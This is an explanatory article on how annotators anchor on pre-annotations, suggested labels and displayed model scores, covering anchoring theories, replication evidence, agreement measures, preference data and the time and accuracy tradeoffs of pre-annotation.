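# Anchoring of annotators on pre-annotations, suggested labels and displayed model scores

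## What pre-annotation is and what counts as anchoring

Data annotation means labeling texts, images or recordings so that they can be used to train or test a computer model. Annotators may mark the part of speech of a single word or decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Pre-annotation is a shortcut in which a model, or sometimes an earlier annotator, drafts a label and the annotator then checks and corrects it.

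*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces pre-annotation to the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed English from the early 1990s. The treebank's makers reported that correcting a program's output was much faster than working from scratch and gave more consistent and better labels. Speed is still the main attraction. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators needed almost 1.7 times as long to analyse sentences from scratch as to correct a parser's draft.

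A draft label can also change the judgment of the person who checks it. Anchoring occurs when seeing a value beforehand moves a judge's assessment of an item closer to that value than it would otherwise have been. The value can be a draft label, a model's confidence or another rater's verdict, and the judge can be a person or a language model grading outputs.

### One text through two workflows

HumanSignal's *Import pre-annotated data into Label Studio*, part of the manual for the labelling program Label Studio, uses a short text as an example. The text begins "All that changed when he was 27 and he came to Jerusalem" and later mentions a weekend when Easter and Passover coincided. The annotator has to mark names, dates, places and other items, using eleven categories.

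An annotator who works from scratch sees only the text and the list of categories. "Jerusalem" is easy to label, but it is harder to decide whether "27", which is an age, should be labeled a Date, a Fact or not labeled, and whether "the weekend" is a Date or a Time. The annotator's decision is a blind label because it was made without seeing a suggestion, a score or another person's verdict.

In the correcting workflow the annotator opens the same text with marks already on it. The manual supplies example drafts from two models, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1:

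| Words in the text | Draft of model one | Draft of model two |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Date (0.70) | Date (0.55) |
| Jerusalem | Location (0.65) | Location (0.40) |
| the weekend | Date (0.95) | Time (0.32) |
| Easter | Date (0.50) | Location (0.22) |
| Passover | no mark | Date (0.96) |

If the project's owner has turned on the display of predictions, Label Studio copies the draft into each new annotation, and the annotator can sort the marks by score. Both drafts label the age as a date, so an annotator correcting either one has to notice the odd label and undo it. The empty cell shows that model one's draft leaves "Passover" unmarked, which also suggests to the annotator that there is nothing to label. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* reports annotating from scratch, even though a tool was available to mark drug reactions in advance, partly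 for fear of missing reactions that the tool had left unmarked.

A "suggestion" is any proposed label that an annotator sees before deciding, whether or not it is pre-filled. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tried a plain line of suggested tags under the text, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and highlighting of the suggested answers on the form. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed annotators a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions and a figure "according to the AI", and asked them to confirm or reject the figure. The review screen in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) displays candidate labels from a language-model judge but has no approve button. Reviewers must pick a label from the full list themselves, which makes it slightly harder to accept a candidate without checking it.

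The source can also be a person. Kili Technology's *Importing labels* describes loading labels that people made in earlier projects so that new annotators can start from them. Berzak and colleagues gave reviewers grammatical analyses from either a parser or a fellow annotator, without telling them which. In one fragment, "you need help", the reviewer changed "help" from a verb to a noun and approved the other words. Every line carried a # sign that the reviewer had to delete, so nobody could approve a line by overlooking it.

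A model's output can anchor a judgment only if the annotator sees it before making that judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's output only after annotators had committed to a first judgment. That first judgment is a blind label, even though the model's answer appears on the same screen a moment later.

### Anchoring as a difference between two conditions

Measuring anchoring requires comparing the labels people assign when they see suggestions with blind labels for the same items. A high rate of agreement with suggestions is not enough, because annotators who accept 85% of a model's drafts may have a good model. Schroeder and colleagues built their experiment around this comparison. Separate groups of annotators assigned themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five people labeling each excerpt. The overlap between the majority's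 labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when annotators saw GPT-4's labels. This increase of more than 40 points is the anchoring effect for that task and model. Suggestions closer to what people would have chosen anyway leave less room for a shift.

Some comparisons of labelling with and without pre-annotations show almost no difference. For *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists corrected a language model's drafts of data from cancer reports, then redid 196 cases without the draft. Their agreement with each other hardly changed, and in 72 of 93 comparisons it stayed the same. This is a reason not to assume that every draft anchors every expert, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with annotators new to the cases. The pathologists had already labelled these cases, and agreement between two people is only an indirect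 sign of how far each has moved towards the draft.

A simple model helps with the arithmetic. Suppose the annotator adopts the suggestion outright in a share λ of decisions, the copying rate, and judges the rest as if blind. If the annotator alone is right with probability h and the suggestion with probability m, the finished labels are right with probability

λm + (1 − λ)h.

The formula simplifies how real annotators behave, but it shows that copying suggestions raises accuracy when they are more accurate than the annotator's own labels and lowers it when they are less accurate.

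### When following a suggestion is the sensible thing to do

A shift towards a suggestion is not in itself a mistake, because a suggestion is evidence. Take an item with two possible answers, yes and no, equally common. An annotator who is right 80% of the time reads it and thinks yes. The screen shows no, from a model that is right 95% of the time. Assume that the two make their errors independently. Bayes' rule weighs each possible truth by how probable it makes this particular disagreement:

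- If the truth is no: 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.095
- If the truth is yes: 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.020

The probability that the correct label is "no" is therefore 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.020), or about 83%, so the annotator should accept the model's label. In 100 items of this kind, the annotator and the model will disagree on about 23, and the model will be right on 19 of those.

If the model is right only 60% of the time, the weights become 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.060 for no and 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.160 for yes. The probability of no falls to 27%, so the annotator should keep their own label. The two disagree on 44 items in 100, and the annotator is right on 32 of those.

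These calculations depend heavily on two assumptions, that the annotator is 80% accurate on every item and that the annotator's and model's errors are independent. The 80% is actually an average, and an annotator who is 99% sure about a particular item should keep that answer even against the better model (the odds are then 99 to 19 in the annotator's favour). Independence is also doubtful where the same ambiguous items confuse both the annotator and the model, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

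Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use the same rule to describe bias by raising the evidence from the AI's output to a power β. A rational judge has β = 1, and anchoring means β above 1. With the 60% model, the output favours no by 1.5 to 1 while the annotator's own reading favours yes by 4 to 1, so β would have to exceed about 3.4 before the annotator switched to no. Their definition covers only the excess influence of the output, whereas defining anchoring by the two conditions covers the whole shift, justified or not. The advantage of the broader definition is that a project can measure the shift by hiding the display from some annotators. Whether the shift was justified is a separate question, which depends on how good the suggestions were.

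Outside annotation, people on average seem to defer too little to a strong model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Partial copying would produce this pattern. With the 95% model and λ = 0.5, accuracy is 87.5%, between the annotator's 80% and the model's 95%.

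With a weak model the formula is too pessimistic. It predicts 70% for the 60% model, which is worse than no help. But *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found gains from combining people with AI when the people were stronger. Those people must have followed the AI more often when it was right, rather than copying it at random. The 2026 update is less encouraging, because it found that combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger.

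### Counting accepted and rejected suggestions

Beck and colleagues sort an annotator's decisions by whether the suggestion was correct and whether the annotator accepted it. The numbers below, sorted the same way, are for 100 suggestions from the 60% model and an annotator who copies the suggestion half the time and otherwise labels correctly 80% of the time.

| | Suggestion correct (60) | Suggestion wrong (40) |
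|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts | 54, correct label | 24, undercorrection |
| Annotator rejects or changes | 6, overcorrection | 16, error caught |

Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that they reject or change, here 6 of 60, or 10%. With more than two possible labels, an annotator can also replace a wrong suggestion with a different wrong label, which still counts as a catch under this scheme.

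Neither rate measures anchoring on its own. If the same annotator had worked without seeing the suggestions, 8 of the 40 wrong suggestions would have matched the annotator's own mistakes, so the display accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points. A high rate also does not prove bad judgment. Research on human use of AI commonly calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them. But an annotator who cannot tell the 95% model's good suggestions from its bad ones does best by accepting them all, which results in 100% undercorrection and 95% accuracy.

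*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by looking only at items on which the person's own prior judgment differs from the AI's. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI on those items, and compares it with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. In the examples above, that decision-maker would always follow the 95% model and never follow the 60% model.

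### Agreement, gold labels and preference data

The two-by-two table requires the right answers, which most projects lack for most of their items. They fall back on inter-annotator agreement, usually with a correction for chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate Cohen's kappa, the best-known such measure, with two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

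| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, an observed agreement of 0.70. Two people who chose labels at random, at the same overall rates, would have an expected agreement of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved, which here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses a related formula that counts disagreements. The chance correction assumes that the two people work independently, so a suggestion that both have seen can raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Even without a suggestion, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio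 point out.

Shared errors do the most damage in gold labels, the labels that a project treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to compare random and patterned mistakes. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the mistakes were random, the network largely ignored them and scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low levels of agreement it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. Errors from pre-annotations tend to be patterned. A model that marks one age as a date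 will probably mark thousands of others the same way, and if annotators leave those marks in place, the gold labels will treat ages as dates even though nobody decided that they should.

All of this assumes that an item has one right answer, which is not true of every task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats an annotator's label as a measurement, a true value plus error, and allows for tasks in which the true value differs between annotators. Judging whether a remark is hateful may be such a task, whereas reading a figure from an emissions table is not. When the true value differs, the spread of honest answers is part of what the project set out to record, and a suggestion that draws five people to one answer destroys that information even if the answer is reasonable. In the vaccination excerpts of Schroeder and colleagues, the majority of blind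 annotators found the motive "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, compared with 19 when text suggestions were displayed. An analyst would describe the community differently depending on which set of labels they used, and there is no answer key to settle which description is right.

Preference data raise the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical record as a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. Two reasonable raters may choose differently. Developers use such records to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual method, which takes the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 to be 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores. Two responses with equal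 scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a suggestion on the screen swayed some of those choices, the reward model learns the swayed preferences, and a later auditor cannot tell which choices were swayed if the records hold only prompts and responses.

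## Why a displayed value pulls a judgment, and which findings replicate

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people given the number 10 and 45% for people given 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

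The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, whereas a suggestion in a labelling project comes from a model or a colleague and is often right. Psychologists have nonetheless done most of their work with arbitrary or nearly arbitrary numbers, and their experiments are the best place to look for the reasons why a displayed value pulls a judgment. These reasons matter in practice because some imply that a warning or a bonus for accuracy would weaken the pull, while others imply that neither would do much.

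### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), introduced a measure that researchers can compare across questions. It divides the distance between the two groups' estimates by the distance between their anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

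Jacowitz and Kahneman also used a calibration group that answered the questions without an anchor. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that a "high" anchor was about equally extreme for every question. The calibration group's answers are equivalent to blind labels, and researchers can use them to measure each anchor's effect separately. If a blind group had put the share of African countries at 30%, the low anchor would have pulled people 5 points out of a possible 20 (0.25), and the high anchor 15 points out of a possible 35 (0.43).

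If a share λ of people copy the anchor and everyone else answers as if blind, with an average of b, the group averages are λ × high + (1 − λ)b and λ × low + (1 − λ)b. Their difference is λ × (high − low), so an index calculated from means instead of medians equals the copying rate λ. An index of 0.36 could therefore mean that 36% of people copied the anchor, but it would also result if nobody copied and everyone moved 36% of the way towards it. The individual answers can distinguish the two cases, because copying leaves a cluster of answers exactly on the displayed value.

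### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich later described the adjustment as a loop, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water. They decide that 0°C is too warm, lower the number and check again, stopping at the first number that seems plausible. If they would have accepted anything from −15°C to −35°C, they stop near −15°C, the end of the range closest to 0°C.

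In one of the original anchoring experiments, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little.

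If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one study, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Estimates were 1,629 km higher after high hints than after low hints when people had about two minutes for the task, and 1,507 km higher when they had no time limit, a difference well within chance. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02. The researchers would discard the adjustment model in its current form, but they still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising idea, perhaps one in which people move away from the anchor and then partly back.

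Adjustment also does not easily explain the effect of plausible anchors. Someone who finds an asking price of $77,900 reasonable for a house has no reason to adjust away from it, yet prices like this do pull estimates. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed a theory, usually called selective accessibility, that the comparison itself changes what people remember. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river that long and thinks of facts that would fit, such as how far the United States extends from north to south. Those facts are still fresh when the person then estimates the length.

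To test the selective recall explanation, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, with similar questions about its width and about Cologne Cathedral. Some students then estimated the same dimension, and the others estimated a different one. When the dimension stayed the same, the high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart. When the dimension changed, for example from height to width, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. If the number had just stuck in people's minds, it should have worked equally well for both. But the evidence is weak, with only eight students in each condition, and selective recall isn't needed to explain the result. Students who treated the anchor as a hint about a building's height would also have had little reason to use it when estimating the width.

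More direct tests have not supported the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) found no evidence of selective recall in five experiments. Four tested for a result that earlier researchers had treated as a signature of selective recall, and the fifth used a different method. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, participants compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If the comparison had brought matching facts to mind, the examples should have leaned towards the anchor, but they did not.

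Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean without changing what a person believes. *Variations on anchoring* describes their experiments, in which people judged the weight of a wolf and then the weight of a giraffe. The first judgment affected the second only if both used the same scale. After thinking about a 40-kilogram wolf, 500 kilograms sounds enormous, so someone who still believes giraffes are enormous may give a smaller number than they otherwise would have.

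This kind of distortion should be short-lived, because the next number would distort the scale again. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare each of thirteen objects with its own random number, all on one scale, before estimating anything. Each estimate was still biased towards its own object's number. The theory also cannot explain the four experiments in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), where an anchor in one unit influenced a judgment in another. Scale distortion may contribute in some cases, but it cannot be the general cause.

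The remaining explanation, and the simplest, is that people take the number as a hint. An experimenter who asks whether a tower is taller than 150 metres has presumably chosen 150 for a reason. The pull does seem to depend on how informative the number looks. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found weaker effects, or none, for random numbers. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which the researchers varied the features of the task, and less informative anchors had less influence there too. But hints are probably not the whole explanation. The wheel of fortune influenced people who could see it spin, and Strack and Mussweiler told their students that the values were random, so that nobody would read anything into them, yet the anchors still worked.

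### Warnings, incentives and expertise

The explanations lead to different expectations about how to weaken the pull:

| Explanation | Warning people | Paying for accuracy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Helps if people then keep adjusting | Helps for the same reason | Helps, because fewer values seem plausible |
| Selective recall | Helps only if people look for contrary facts | Little effect | No pull on someone who knows the answer |
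| Changed reading of the scale | Little effect | Little effect | Helps people who know what the numbers stand for |
| Number taken as a hint | Helps if people learn that the number is uninformative | Depends on how good the hint seems | Helps, because people have better evidence of their own |

Warning people about anchoring does not seem to be enough. Röseler and colleagues (2024) repeated three influential experiments with 657 people and found that a warning made no difference, whether people generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter supplied it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists another failure to reproduce the benefit of warnings that Epley and Gilovich had reported. However, debiasing did reduce anchoring in the metastudy. These results may not conflict, because debiasing can involve more than a warning, such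 as asking people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong.

The three replications also found that cognitive load, such as having to remember something else while answering, did not strengthen anchoring. The metastudy, which is about three times as large, found that it did. Its results fit adjustment better than selective recall, and they also fit an account in which anchoring comes partly from noisy judgment. Neither finding about load matters much for hurried annotators, since the time-pressure studies found no effect of haste itself.

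The evidence is also split on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller effects in experiments with incentives, but those experiments differ from the others in many ways. The metastudy is a better test because the researchers controlled who had an incentive. In it, incentives had little or no effect on anchoring, as Tversky and Kahneman had also found. A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to try harder, but they may not know whether to move their estimate up or down.

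All four explanations allow expertise to reduce anchoring, so we cannot use evidence that it does to choose between them. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring. But experts are still affected. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes judges whose sentences were almost eight months longer after a prosecutor demanded 34 months than after a demand of 12 months. Eight months out of a difference of 22 gives an index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune, although a prosecutor's demand, unlike the wheel's number, is supposed to be relevant.

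*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects in doctors' judgments, and making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce these effects. A labelling project should therefore not assume that using specialists or asking annotators to justify their labels will prevent anchoring.

### How well the effect itself replicates

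The basic anchoring effect replicates, although researchers disagree about its causes. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked 36 groups, more than 6,000 people in all, four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. For every question, the high and low anchors produced estimates more than one standard deviation apart.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between estimates made after high and low anchors (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect remains large after correcting for extensive publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of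 any particular display.

*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combines individual answers from 96 studies, with 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people. Effects were similar in published and unpublished studies, and in studies with and without preregistration. This suggests that selective publication doesn't account for most of the effect, since unpublished studies should then show a weaker one.

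Anchoring effects are smaller when researchers compare an anchor with no anchor, which is usually the relevant comparison for a labelling project. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled experiments on legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. A likely reason is that studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, so the measured difference includes both the upward and the downward pull.

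Some of the more surprising claims have not held up, including the claim that a number can influence a judgment even if nobody asks people to consider it, like the number on an athlete's shirt. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects this claim and notes that Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020, after a meta-analysis and new experiments. The large meta-analysis also found reduced or null effects for incidental numbers. An item's serial number in the corner of a labelling screen is therefore unlikely to bias the label. A predicted rating beside the rating field is more likely to, because the annotator has good reason to consider it as a possible answer.

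Anchoring is less clearly established for prices. Economists have shown people a number, then asked what they would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 such studies because strong, consistent early results had given way to weaker, less consistent ones. Preferences may therefore be harder to shift than factual estimates. This is slightly encouraging for preference data, but choosing between two chatbot answers is not much like naming a price, and a displayed verdict about the answers carries more information than an arbitrary number.

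Researchers have also failed to find a stable trait of being easily anchored. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and could not measure individuals' susceptibility reliably. A person who is strongly influenced by one anchor may hardly respond to the next. Screening annotators with general-knowledge anchoring questions, such as the length of a river or the height of a tower, would therefore be a mistake. Annotators may still differ in how often they accept suggestions, since that can depend on habits such as whether they read the whole text.

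### From numbers to categories

Most labels are categories rather than quantities. There is no midpoint between "Date" and "Fact" where an annotator could stop adjusting, and two experiments suggest that anchors have much less effect when people have to choose between fixed answers.

In one of the time-pressure studies, sixty people saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15". They then chose between the correct count of the letter b and a wrong one. When there was a hint, the wrong count was closer to it than the correct count was. The hints did not significantly increase wrong choices. However, the results leaned in the expected direction, and the researchers had planned for 100 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

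The other is the study of doctors, which also included patients. The anchors changed people's numerical judgments considerably but did not change which treatment they chose. Perhaps people choose treatment once the risk passes some threshold. If a doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 10%, an anchor that raises the estimate from 25% to 50% does not change the decision. Similarly, a displayed toxicity score might shift an annotator's own score for a comment a lot but seldom change a yes-or-no label, unless the comment is borderline.

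These results seem to conflict with the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which seeing GPT-4's labels changed annotators' choices a great deal, even though those labels were also categories. The difference is probably in what people saw. In the letter experiment, the hint was not one of the two possible answers, and in the medical study, the anchor did not name a treatment. A suggested label is one of the available answers, so the annotator can accept it as it is.

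For categorical labels, the most useful explanation is therefore that people treat the suggestion as a hint. A model's label is usually a good hint, and in the metastudy, anchors had more influence when they were more informative. Annotators who cannot tell an accurate model from a poor one will give the poor model's labels too much weight, even if they are reasoning rationally.

Adjustment carries over to labels in a modified form. An annotator who sees "27" already marked as a Date may only ask whether Date is acceptable. If it seems good enough, the annotator never considers Fact or leaving it unlabeled. This would make judgments of ambiguous items especially easy to sway, because several labels would seem acceptable. Selective recall could work in a similar way. Seeing "Time" beside "the weekend" may bring to mind reasons for calling a weekend a time. This is plausible, but the failed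 tests with numbers are a reason not to rely on it.

A changed reading of the scale applies only where annotators give numbers, such as a quality score from 1 to 10. Even there, the form of the answer matters. In another of the time-pressure studies, people marked the distance between two cities on a horizontal line that already carried a marker for the anchor. They moved away from the marker: an anchor 100 km higher went with estimates about 56 km lower. A follow-up comparison of response scales was inconclusive, so it would be premature to expect this from every slider. It does mean that a project cannot take the direction of the effect for granted when it swaps a text box for a slider. (Language models used as judges can also shift towards a score in their prompt, but these theories concern people.)

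### Automation bias and dependent verification

Two other bodies of research explain why people accept suggestions, and neither explanation depends on numbers. One is on pilots, operators and others who work with automated aids. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of looking for information oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it.

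In the Label Studio example, leaving "27" marked as a Date would be an error of commission (if the project does not count ages as dates), and overlooking the unmarked "Passover" would be an error of omission. Numerical anchoring does little to explain the omission, since the annotator stopped searching and there was no value to be pulled towards. Accepting the wrong date need not involve a distorted judgment either, because the annotator may never have formed a judgment.

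The other explanation comes from survey statistics, particularly work on coding quality associated with the Swedish statistician Lars Lyberg. When people describe their job in their own words, a coder assigns the description an official occupation code, and a second person may then check it. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer again without seeing the first code. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first code and decides whether to keep it. Correcting a pre-annotation is dependent verification with a model as the first coder.

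Someone who codes a job description from scratch has to find the best code, whereas someone who is shown a code only has to decide whether it is defensible, and a vague description may fit several codes. Keeping a code also takes less work than searching a long list for a better one. If nearly all the codes are right, checkers rarely find errors and become less attentive. They may also keep a doubtful code because they trust the first coder.

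These considerations suggest remedies that would not apply to the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Making a correction as quick as an approval could change how many wrong labels survive a review, though it would not have changed anyone's estimate of African membership in the United Nations. Payment may also work better for annotation. A bonus for accuracy is little help to someone who has no idea how many countries belong to the United Nations, but an annotator who can find the right label by rereading the text only needs a reason to reread it. Beck and colleagues tested ideas of this kind on annotators in an experiment with emissions tables.

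## Deciding whether to pre-annotate: time saved and accuracy

Most projects pre-annotate to save time, so the person planning one needs to know whether correcting drafts will be faster than labelling from scratch. Suppose an annotator takes s seconds to label an item from scratch and v seconds to check a draft, and each correction takes another c seconds. If a share e of the drafts is wrong, correcting takes v + e·c seconds per item on average. Pre-annotation then saves time only if

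e < (s − v)/c.

With s = 60, v = 30 and c = 50, the break-even error rate is 30/50, or 0.6. Drafts that are wrong half the time would still save 5 seconds per item. But if the annotator has to read a long document either way, checking may take 50 seconds instead of 30, and the break-even rate falls to 0.2:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Seconds per item, checking takes 30 | Seconds per item, checking takes 50 |
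|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 |
| 40% | 50 | 70 |
| 60% | 60 | 80 |

Even perfect drafts cannot save more than s − v. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) cites an experiment by Alex and colleagues in which curators extracted protein interactions from scientific papers. Perfect drafts cut the curators' time by a little over a third, so checking alone took almost two thirds as long as working without a draft. Imperfect drafts cut it by a little under a quarter.

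A project can estimate v and c from a short trial with a timer running. The average time on drafts that annotators leave unchanged is roughly v, and the extra time on drafts that they change is roughly c. (Items that need correcting tend to be harder, so this probably overstates c.)

The rule leaves out the time it takes to produce the drafts. If someone spends 40 hours setting up a model and each draft saves 20 seconds, the project has to label 7,200 items to make up for those hours.

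It also assumes that annotators correct every wrong draft. Suppose 40% of the drafts are wrong and annotators let 60% of those through. They make only 16 corrections per 100 items, and the average time per item is 38 seconds rather than 50. The project appears to save 22 seconds per item, but 12 of those seconds come from uncorrected errors. A time saving is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy.

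### Part-of-speech tags

Tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on should suit pre-annotation well, because people can check a tag quickly and automatic taggers are usually right. Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, tested this before choosing to build the Penn Treebank by correcting a program's output. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand, then corrected the program's drafts of four others of the same length. Tagging by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words and correcting took 20. Annotators disagreed with each other on 7.2% of words when they tagged by hand and 4.1% when they corrected drafts. Their error rate against a benchmark was 5.4% by hand and 4.0% with drafts, which themselves differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words.

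The comparison favours correcting in two ways. Everyone tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting but only 6 of tagging. The benchmark also came from tags in the Brown Corpus, an older collection used to train the tagger. The researchers corrected the benchmark carefully, but any mistakes they missed could have appeared in the drafts too, and would then have counted as correct.

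Fort and Sagot's experiment makes it less likely that practice explains the time saving. Their two annotators each took about 2.5 minutes to correct the best drafts of ten sentences. They tagged by hand later, when they had more practice, but needed about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes for ten sentences.

The experiment also shows that drafts don't have to be highly accurate to be quick to correct. Fort and Sagot trained eight versions of one tagger on between 10 and almost 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Only the least accurate version made correcting significantly slower. Drafts with 81.6% accuracy were about as quick to correct as drafts with 96.4%, probably because the annotators spent most of their time reading, whatever the quality of the draft. The 81.6% tagger was trained on only 50 sentences, which either annotator could have tagged by hand in under an hour.

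Accuracy was more sensitive to the quality of the drafts. Each annotator tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected drafts of the same sentences, half from the best tagger and half from the 81.6% one:

| | Best drafts: by hand → corrected | 81.6% drafts: by hand → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.1% → 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1% → 97.1% | 94.6% → 95.2% |

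The best drafts helped the weaker annotator and made almost no difference to the stronger one. The 81.6% drafts made the stronger annotator less accurate, even though that annotator had already tagged the same sentences once. The drop was only about 12 words out of 523, so it could be the result of a single bad session. Fort and Sagot attribute it to a lapse in concentration, since the mistakes were obvious and both annotators said they had concentrated more without a draft. Still, a project that measured only time would have concluded that the 81.6% drafts were as good as the best ones.

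The stronger annotator's mistakes were also more scattered in hand tagging and more systematic with the best drafts, where past participles were often tagged as adjectives, a typical mistake of the tagger that produced those drafts. Patterned errors of this kind caused the harm in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

### Names and clinical entities

Finding names in a text is harder because the annotator has to notice each name before labelling it. A pre-annotated draft can therefore omit names, but these omissions add little extra time because the annotator would have had to find those names anyway.

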